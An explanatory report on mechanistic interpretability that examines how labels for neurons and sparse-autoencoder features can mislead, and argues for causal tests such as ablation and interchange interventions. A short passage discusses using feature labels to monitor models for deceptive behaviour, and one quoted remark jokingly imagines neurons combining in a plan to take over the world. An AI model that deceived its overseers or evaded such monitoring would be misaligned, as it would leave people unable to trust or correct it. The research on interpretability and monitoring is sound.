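# Feature labels in mechanistic interpretability: how they can mislead, and the case for causal evidence

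## What features and their labels are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the numbers inside the network without anyone deciding what each part will do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One common way is to split the network's internal activity into units, called features, and give each feature a short name in ordinary language, called a label.

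Feature labels are brief. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) lists 29 of them for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. For example, feature 8680572 is labeled "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants", and feature 24442848 is labeled "Gender bias awareness". How accurately a label describes the model depends on where features come from and how they are named, though it is easy to read a label as a plain fact.

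### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes how likely each possible next token is. It does this in a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. A neuron is one position in this list, and the neuron's activation is the number at that position.

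Researchers also treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across neurons, such as "neuron 3 up, neuron 90 down by half as much". To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, they multiply each neuron's number by its weight in the pattern and add the results. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with all the weight on one position.

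Neurons were the obvious first candidates for units with a meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that would be easy to interpret. Its activation would be high when the token is the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing it would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short name fits them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

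A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active on any given token, their slightly overlapping directions interfere little, so a network could represent far more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many features and look polysemantic.

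Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which they have another cause. A model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both, even though the example contains no superposition.

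### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers stopped naming neurons and looked for better directions to name instead. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on about 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

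The encoder turns an activation into feature activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here **x** is the model's activation, a list of *n* = 512 numbers, and **f** is the list of *m* = 4,096 feature activations. *W<sub>e</sub>* is an *m* × *n* table of learned weights, with one row per feature. The encoder first subtracts a learned offset, **b**<sub>d</sub>, from **x**. A second learned offset, **b**<sub>e</sub>, has one number per feature, which makes that feature easier or harder to switch on. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation.

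The decoder goes back the other way:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

**x̂** is the rebuilt activation. *W<sub>d</sub>* is an *n* × *m* matrix of weights, and each column is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, sums the products, and adds back the offset **b**<sub>d</sub>.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

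$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

*X* is the collection of activations used for training and |*X*| is its size, so the formula is an average. The first term in the bracket is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. The columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* all have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without switching any features off, by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening the columns to compensate.

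Every term here concerns the activation **x** and the attempt to copy it. None measures what a feature means to a person or how it affects what the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues consider it an advantage that the output is left out, because the features' effects on it can then serve as a check. Researchers hope that a rarely active unit will stand for one thing, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that sparsity is a good enough proxy for this.

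An SAE's features are not a simple inventory of the model, for two further reasons. First, researchers choose how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues split the same 512 neurons into as few as 512 features and as many as 131,072. Second, the SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and sometimes badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

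In much of the literature, and in this report, any unit of an SAE counts as a "feature", whether or not anyone has found out what it does. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By their definition, a newly labeled SAE unit is only a candidate feature. To avoid confusion, some researchers call the unit a "latent" instead.

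### How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE outputs unlabeled numbers. The largest one Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet has around 34 million units, too many for people to read through, so a language model writes the labels. Suppose one unit, feature 2,071, has no label yet (the feature and its examples are invented).

The researchers first run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and record the activation of feature 2,071 on every token. It is zero on nearly all of them. They then keep the tokens with the highest activations, each with a little of the surrounding text, as the top-activating examples. Suppose these include a notice that the 7.42 to Leeds is running forty minutes late, a news item about passengers stuck on a platform for two hours, and a message from someone who missed an interview because her train never came. The researchers give these excerpts to a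 language model, usually with the active tokens marked, and prompt it to describe what they have in common. The output is "train delays", which the researchers store in the database as the feature's label.

Many teams also score how well the label predicts the feature's activation on other text, but that score also concerns only when the feature is active. None of these steps involves changing feature 2,071 and observing the output. The excerpts and the label would be the same even if the feature had no effect on the model's output, including what it writes about late trains. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out more generally that automated labels rest entirely on activations over samples of text and are in principle independent of any influence on behaviour.

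Some labelling also takes into account a feature's effect on the output. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate features by hand, the rater also saw which next tokens each feature directly made more likely. Agreement between those tokens and the rater's interpretation could earn at most 3 of the 14 points on the scale. This provides more evidence than excerpts alone, but it covers only a feature's direct effect on the next token. In a model with many layers, a feature can also affect the output through later layers.

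### From "active on" to "thinks about"

The objection to feature labels is easiest to see as a chain of claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Feature 2,071 is active on these excerpts.
2. Feature 2,071 responds to train delays.
3. The model uses feature 2,071 as a train-delay feature.
4. When feature 2,071 is active, the model is thinking about train delays.

The labelling procedure shows that the feature is active on the excerpts, but a reader of the label may easily conclude that the model is thinking about trains. Each step from the first claim to the second needs its own evidence.

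Saying that the feature responds to train delays makes a claim about all text, including text that nobody has yet run through the model. It also implies that other descriptions are wrong. The excerpts fit "train delays", but they fit "waiting", "complaints about a service" and "lateness of any kind" just as well, and only new inputs, such as a late bus or a punctual train, can show which description is right. All of these descriptions may be wrong. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are stable and reusable inside a network but have no natural description in human terms. The language model will still return a phrase for such a concept, because it was prompted to give one.

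A feature can respond to a property of a text without the model using that property. An activation encodes information if someone can read it off, but the model uses that information only if its output depends on it. Interpretability researchers encountered this problem well before SAEs, in work with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The information it finds may be a by-product that the rest of the network never uses.

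Top-activating examples are observations, so collecting more of them does not show whether anything else in the model depends on the feature. A wall thermometer and the sensor in a thermostat both track the heat in a room, but the boiler depends only on the sensor. Someone who logged both readings all winter would see the same curve twice. Holding an ice cube against each is an experiment that reveals the difference, because both readings drop but only the thermostat's drop turns the boiler on.

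Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's value while the model runs. They can remove its contribution (ablation), turn it up or down as the model writes (steering), or swap in the value it has on a different text (an interchange intervention). If changing a feature labeled "late trains" makes the model lose track of late trains or bring them up unprompted, there is some reason to say that the model uses the feature. Under the working definition that Ronge and colleagues take from Freiesleben (2026), a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. Freiesleben gives the example of a part that is active whenever the network adds, and without which the network can no longer do sums it used to get right.

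This definition does not require the model to "think about" anything. A feature that was active on reports of late trains and only made the word "delayed" more likely would arguably meet both conditions, but few people would call that thinking about a train. Anyone who claims that the model is thinking about a train has to say what else must be true of the model and how to check it. Neither the feature's label nor a single successful intervention provides those further criteria or a way to test them.

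Developers of these methods often agree with much of this. Ronge and colleagues report that Durmus and her co-authors at Anthropic regard automated labels only as hypotheses about the concepts that features might correspond to. The text they cite, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), warns that its labels "may not be entirely accurate" and refers to "our initial hypotheses about what certain features correspond to". It explains that the researchers identified features by the contexts in which they are active, not by the behaviours they produce, and that there is no inherent reason for the two to match. For instance, a label that mentions bias doesn't show whether turning the feature up will make the model more or less biased.

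The dispute is often more about how researchers later treat a label than about its status when it is new. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom build these tools, write that interpretability research has commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions. The wording of labels makes this easy. "Asian food, cuisine, ingredients, restaurants" names a topic. In the same table, another feature is described as one "for increasing harmlessness", which is a claim about its effect on the model, and "Gender bias awareness" sounds like a claim about what the model is aware of. Yet Anthropic describes its labels as capturing the topics of the texts on which the features are active.

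How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Sharkey and colleagues argue that even a shallow, correlational description can be useful for monitoring. A detector that cannot distinguish a feature that recognises deceptive behaviour from a mechanism that causes it will raise false alarms, but it can still help catch the mechanism. The false alarms are acceptable when someone uses the label to decide which transcripts to read first, but not when they cite it as evidence that the model was deceiving someone.

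## Labels read from a feature's strongest examples

A person or language model can accurately describe a feature's top-activating examples and still mislabel the feature. The examples come from one body of text, which may contain only some of the things the feature responds to. They also show only the feature's strongest activations, although readers take the label to cover its whole range. And the same examples usually fit several descriptions, but the label gives only one.

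### Patterns that come from the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a label can depend on the choice of text. BERT is a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Its final layer produces 768 numbers to represent a whole sentence, and the researchers counted each position in that list as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each neuron they picked, they sorted each dataset by the neuron's activation and read the sentences at the top.

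Neuron 221's strongest examples changed with the dataset, although the model stayed the same. On the Quora questions, the neuron looked easy to label because its strongest examples asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the strongest examples were sentences that opened with a date, such as one about plans for a football stadium in 2006 and another about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

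Other neurons behaved like neuron 221, showing an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was the strongest ten for a neuron or a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly picked sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

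Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the four datasets occupy different regions of the space, so much so that a simple classifier can tell from a sentence's numbers which dataset it came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. Now pick any direction and find the Quora questions that lie furthest along it. They will tend to sit near each other at one edge of the Quora region, and therefore to resemble each other. The novel sentences furthest along the same direction sit at the edge of a different region and resemble each other in some other way. A reader sees a clear pattern both times, even if the direction means nothing. (The paper also lists plain annotator error as a cause.)

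Some directions do mean something, and the paper separates three ways in which a model might store a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global** concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A **dataset-level** concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. Elsewhere, moving the same way does not lead to more mathematics.
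- A **local** concept has no direction at all. Sentences about mathematics cluster together, but there is no line along which they become steadily more common.

Only the global kind would justify a label that applies to all text, but a list of the ten strongest sentences can look equally convincing in all three cases. To tell them apart, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at how often particular words occur across a neuron's full activation range. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rises. In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs they checked showed a steady rise or fall like this. Only 5.9% did so in the same direction in both the novels and the question-answering passages. If the two datasets were unrelated, multiplying the separate rates would give about 3%. So some of these directions keep their meaning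 across datasets, but most of the apparent ones do not.

BERT is a small, old model, and the rate of illusions may not carry over to the units that researchers label now. The neurons in this experiment were positions in BERT's output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why that might matter. A linear system can change coordinates without changing its behaviour, so nothing ties a meaning to one position rather than to a mixture of several. Inside a layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages meanings to line up with single neurons. SAEs likewise look for directions that are rarely active, which random directions are not. Whatever the unit, though, researchers can see only the examples their dataset contains. If the text behind the invented "train delays" feature had no airports in it, the labeller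 could not find out whether late flights also activate the feature. To address this, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

### The rest of the range

Ten sentences out of the 198,085 from novels is about one in 20,000. For a sparse feature the proportion is larger, because the feature is off most of the time, but still small. Suppose a feature labelled "train delays" is active on 20,000 tokens. On the strongest 20 its activation is about 10, and all of them concern late trains. On the other 19,980 it averages 2, and these include cancelled flights, slow queues and a parcel that has not arrived. The strongest examples then account for 200 of a total activation of about 40,000, or 0.5%. If the feature's effect on the rest of the model is proportional to its activation, nearly all of that effect happens on text the labeller never saw.

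The BERT experiment illustrates how arbitrary the cut-off can be. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two datasets and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten of the strongest sentences in one dataset had lower activations than all ten in the other. A labeller using the weaker dataset would name the neuron from sentences that count as middling in the other dataset.

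Many neurons also take negative values, and a list of the highest activations leaves that end out altogether. Some researchers therefore label the two ends of a neuron's range separately and call each end a pole. (An SAE feature of the kind described earlier has only one, because its activation is never negative.)

A feature's strongest examples can't show whether the model uses the feature's weak activations. The weak activations might be noise that doesn't affect later layers, in which case a label based on the strongest examples would describe the activations that matter.

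### The cat-and-car neuron

A labeller who looked at the whole range of activations on many datasets would still have to choose a description. The best-known case of a disputed choice comes from image recognition. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a study of the neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google model that sorts photographs into categories. They described neuron 4e:55 as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Nobody could see what these had in common. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity and helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

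On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, took this back in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the long extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on thezvi, Cammarata opened the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show. He decided on a V shape, since a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports.

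Cammarata supports the new label with images of things other than cats and cars. According to Head Topics, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mentions V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

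If he is right, the old description fit the images but was misleading about the neuron. It lasted six years, even though the model was one of the most closely studied in the field and the people studying it knew that neuron by its number. Automated labelling gives each feature far less attention.

Cammarata thinks the same mistake is behind most reports of polysemantic neurons. He proposes that a neuron starts with one function and then adds related ones, each of which can lead to more, and he calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model made by Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He does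 not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures depend on where he set his thresholds, and when IBTimes UK reported on the essay, the planned accompanying technical paper had not yet appeared.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the total look tidier. If a neuron responded to one thing at its positive end and something unrelated at its negative end, both poles would presumably count toward the 90%, even though the neuron would be polysemantic by the usual definition.

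Press reports have also compared two figures for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. But the two percentages are based on different criteria. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that the older one comes from 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation across different texts. The newer figure is a judgement about how many main meanings a neuron has, and a neuron could have one main meaning even if no short explanation predicted its activation that well.

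With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Better tools and better labels probably account for some of the rise from 1.7% to 70%, but nobody can say how much until someone applies the same criterion to both sets of labels. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, where the model and the unit of counting also differ.

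### Whether "V shape" is a discovery or a loose fit

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The worry is easy to see when one looks for a single description of what activates other neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* mentions two from the image classifier ResNet50. One is highly active on lipstick and wild boars. Another fires for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Only the clocks and locks have dials, but all three can be described as "a rounded body with something long and thin attached" (the hands of a clock, the pointer on a lock,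 the neck of an ostrich). This label took about as long to think of as the V shape did, but nobody has proposed it and there is no reason to believe it.

The ease with which a description comes to mind and the number of examples it covers are weak evidence that it is right. It matters more whether the description rules anything out. The ostrich label does, because it implies that a frying pan or a lollipop should activate the neuron and a digital clock should not. If the clock activated the neuron and the frying pan did not, the label would be wrong, provided that its author did not reinterpret it to fit the result, for example by counting the clock's power cable as a long, thin part.

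The label "V shape" can be adjusted in the same way. The 2020 description included cat legs. A pair of legs makes a V if an upside-down V counts, and researchers should decide whether it does before looking at the activations. The dobermann is also a problem for the label, because its long, tapering head is arguably more pointed than a cat's. Perhaps the neuron responds only to a particular angle, or to a particular outline seen from the front. That would be a good answer, but it is a narrower label than "V shape" and would need to be tested on new images.

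Cammarata's images do make the new label better than a guess. If the neuron detected only cats and cars, the corner of a pool table should leave it inactive, and it does not. The images are less useful against a third possibility, which is that the neuron responds to V shapes and separately to other signs of a cat or a car, such as fur or headlights. His revision of 30 October, which says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, makes this worth checking. Suitable images would give the three descriptions different predictions:

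| Image | "Cat faces and car fronts" | "V shapes" | "V shapes, plus cats and cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's face with its natural outline | Strongly active | Strongly active | Strongly active |
| A bare V drawn on a plain background | Inactive | Strongly active | Active |
| A cat's face edited to have a round outline | Strongly active | Inactive | Active |

Images like those in the top row, which everyone had been looking at since 2020, cannot distinguish between the descriptions. Images from the other two rows could, especially if one person wrote down the predictions first and another chose the images. The flames and the pool table are an informal version of the middle row. The bottom row needs a controlled edit that changes only the outline. A snail's shell is a poor substitute because it also differs from a cat in almost every other way.

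Recursive generalization needs a separate test because no property of the text connects "iy" with "do it yourself". On Cammarata's account, they are connected by the order in which the neuron came to detect them. Copies of the model saved at intervals during training would show whether "iy" came first, then "diy", then the full phrase. If unrelated meanings appeared together, or in no sensible order, it would be more accurate to call the neuron polysemantic than to call those meanings offshoots of one job.

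The essay's most persuasive case of a unifying label is probably a different neuron, from a frontier language model. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing strings of Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, he found words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The connection is not visible in the encoded text, because Base64 turns "pro" into "cHJv". Whether a decoded string contains "pr" is also not a matter of interpretation. It would still help to know how often "pr" turns up in similar strings on which the neuron is inactive.

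Goodfire has also intervened on neurons in Qwen3-32B, rather than InceptionV1 (Yavuz, 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). The model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", which requires it to work out an intermediate answer, Simba. Using a map of which internal units contributed to the answer, Goodfire picked out 18 neurons as a "Lion King" group. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed.

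This is good evidence that the group matters for the riddle, but weaker evidence for the label. "Simba" is also a character in *The Lion King*, so the model still identified the film. When Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions of this kind, their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer. Any damage that made the second step harder might therefore produce "Simba", whatever the neurons represent.

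Another experiment by Yavuz shows how a wrong content label could pass a comparison with random neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed. The neurons therefore seem to carry little information about which capital is correct. Their activation was nearly the same on every question, and the model worked worse without it. On the two-step questions, however, swapping in values from a different question did disturb the answer, so a "Lion King" group could well be specific to its content. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute Goodfire's result. Replacing those neurons' activations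 with the ones from a riddle about another film would test the label directly.

Nanda has another concern, which would remain even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports his view that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but that it is hard to guarantee they have understood all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might combine with a neuron for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. A label describes one unit, but what that unit contributes can depend on which others are active with it.

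### Features without a human name

Cammarata and his critics disagree about how many neurons have a single meaning that a person could state. Barez and colleagues also allow that a unit may have one role in the network and no correct name in any human language. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (lsgos, 2024) explains why researchers should take this possibility seriously. Its author is a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team but writes in a personal capacity.

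lsgos separates two assumptions that people tend to make together. The first is that the network computes with linear features, meaning that its basic variables are directions in activation space. The second is that each of these variables stands for something a person can interpret. If both hold, a large enough catalogue of labeled features would completely describe the model. But neither implies the other, because a network could work entirely with directions, many of which match no human concept, or entirely with interpretable concepts stored in a more complicated format than a direction. In a reply to a commenter, lsgos adds that both ideas might be the wrong way to think about networks.

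Finding directions can be mistaken for finding concepts. An SAE might recover exactly the variables that a model uses, and many of them might still have no short, accurate label. A network is trained to predict well, and the distinctions that help it do so may be ones that people have never had a use for.

Cammarata's own examples partly illustrate this. He describes one neuron as tracking "a sense of righteousness" when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No word exists for that, but the description makes sense once someone has written it. He recommends asking how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, which is a good way to get from "cats and cars" to "V shape" but assumes that a description exists. He writes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer and means that there is "no good explanation yet". The possible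 reasons he lists are bad tools, bad explanations, a badly trained network, recursive generalization and superposition. He does not list the possibility that a neuron has a single role that no human description fits.

Such a neuron would be hard to recognise. Researchers failed for six years to find a unifying name for 4e:55, and then one of them found a candidate in seconds, so a long failure to name a unit does not show that it has no name. Finding a phrase that covers the examples does not show much either, as the ostrich and the clock suggest. Researchers could at least accept partial labels and record which inputs each label predicts correctly or incorrectly, instead of assuming that a better phrase would account for the rest.

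## Why a high label score can hide a wrong label

Researchers record where a label predicts correctly and where it fails, but they usually reduce this record to a single number, the label score. Teams use scores to decide which labels to trust and average scores to compare SAEs. A score depends heavily on which texts are in the test, and a label can do well on those texts and badly on others.

### How researchers score a label

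Simulation is the oldest of the three common methods. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and grade labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the grading. GPT-4 received a label and ten text excerpts, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. Five of the excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were chosen at random from the corpus. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

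Guessing a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2024 that need less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of excerpts, then picks out the excerpts that contain a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the researchers put special characters around some of the tokens in each excerpt. The marked tokens are active in only some of the excerpts, and the language model uses the label to decide which ones are marked correctly.

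Each method can give a high score to a wrong label. Suppose feature 2,071, the invented "train delays" feature, really does respond only to late trains. It is active on the word "late" in a sentence about a train, but not in one about a parcel.

| Method | The judge's task | A wrong label that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guess the activation on every token | "Late trains and late buses", if no excerpt mentions a late bus |
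| Detection | Pick the excerpts on which the feature is active | "Travel", if the inactive excerpts are about recipes and football |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marks are on the active tokens | "The word 'late'", if no excerpt mentions a late parcel |

One well-chosen excerpt would expose the error in each row. None of the three methods tests whether the model uses the feature.

### Testing labels that scored at least 0.8

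Huang and colleagues checked the OpenAI project's labels for 300 neurons, picked at random from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) whose labels scored at least 0.8. They took each label as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on text that fits the label and on no other text.

For each label, they built two sets of sentences. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the active words fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and threw out the invalid and ambiguous ones.

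The first set measures precision, which is how often the neuron is active on text that fits the label. The average was 0.64. The second set measures recall, which is how much of the text that activates the neuron fits the label, and here the average was 0.50. F1 combines the two into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random. The labels were therefore informative, but a third of the text they covered did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of the text that did.

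Despite such high scores, some labels failed on individual examples. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". It was active in a sentence about a class every Wednesday evening but not in one about shopping on Thursday, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

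The test may be too strict about recall. It counts any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A label could fit all the strong activations and still have low recall because it misses weak ones that make no difference to the model. But precision could not have risen if Huang and colleagues had set a higher threshold, because the neuron would have counted as active on no more of the sentences that fit the label.

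Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so someone choosing among these top labels could not have used it to find the accurate ones. All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so a label with a score of 0.9 may still be much better than one with a score of 0.2.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a label might fit a group of neurons better than a single one. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a text fitted a label from the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels. F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier using 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing the neurons by label made little difference once there were enough to combine. In a separate intervention experiment, they found no evidence that the neurons causally mediated the concepts in their labels.

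These are 2023 labels for the neurons of an old model, and newer labelling models may well do better. But a ten-excerpt test has the same weakness regardless of the labeller.

### Errors that the test rarely meets

Huang and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. Unless one of them happens to mention "2001" as well, the mistake can only show up in the five random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

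$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in 0.1% of excerpts, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The test therefore misses the error about 199 times out of 200. The researchers would need 693 random excerpts for an even chance of catching it and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Even if the excerpts expose the error, the score might stay high. Suppose that each excerpt has 64 tokens, that "2000" appears once in each of the top five, and that "2001" appears once in total across the other five. Suppose also that every activation and every guess is either fully on or fully off. GPT-4 then correctly marks five tokens as on and wrongly marks one, out of 640 tokens. The correlation between its guesses and the real activations is still 0.91, so the label would remain among those that score at least 0.8.

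The same arithmetic applies to anything a label leaves out. If the neuron is also moderately active on "pizza", and "pizza" appears in 0.1% of excerpts, a random sample of five excerpts will include the word about 0.5% of the time.

Detection tests can use more excerpts, but they are still poor at exposing labels that are too broad when the inactive excerpts are chosen at random. Suppose feature 2,071 has the label "travel" but is active on just 100 excerpts, all about late trains, in a corpus of a million. Another 19,900 excerpts are about other kinds of travel. A judge uses the label to pick out the active excerpts from a set of 50 active and 50 random inactive ones. The judge picks all 50 active excerpts and wrongly includes about one inactive excerpt, since roughly 2% of random excerpts are about travel. Its accuracy is about 99%. Across the whole corpus, however, the label fits 20,000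 excerpts and the feature is active on only 100 of them, so the label's precision is 0.5%.

A test like this mostly rewards recall, because a broader label covers more of the active excerpts and rarely loses score for being too broad. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), McCann, an independent researcher, calls this a recall bias and credits *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) with formalising it. Ma and colleagues find that automated labels tend to be too broad and often ignore a feature's second or third meaning. They propose testing labels on close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature.

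For the label "travel", good close negatives would be texts about a train that arrived on time and a crowded airport. The judge would have to say that both fit the label, and because the feature doesn't activate on either, both would count against the label. Which wrong labels close negatives can expose depends on how the researchers measure resemblance. If they group texts by topic, they would find the train that arrived on time, but they might never find the late parcel that rules out the label "the word 'late'".

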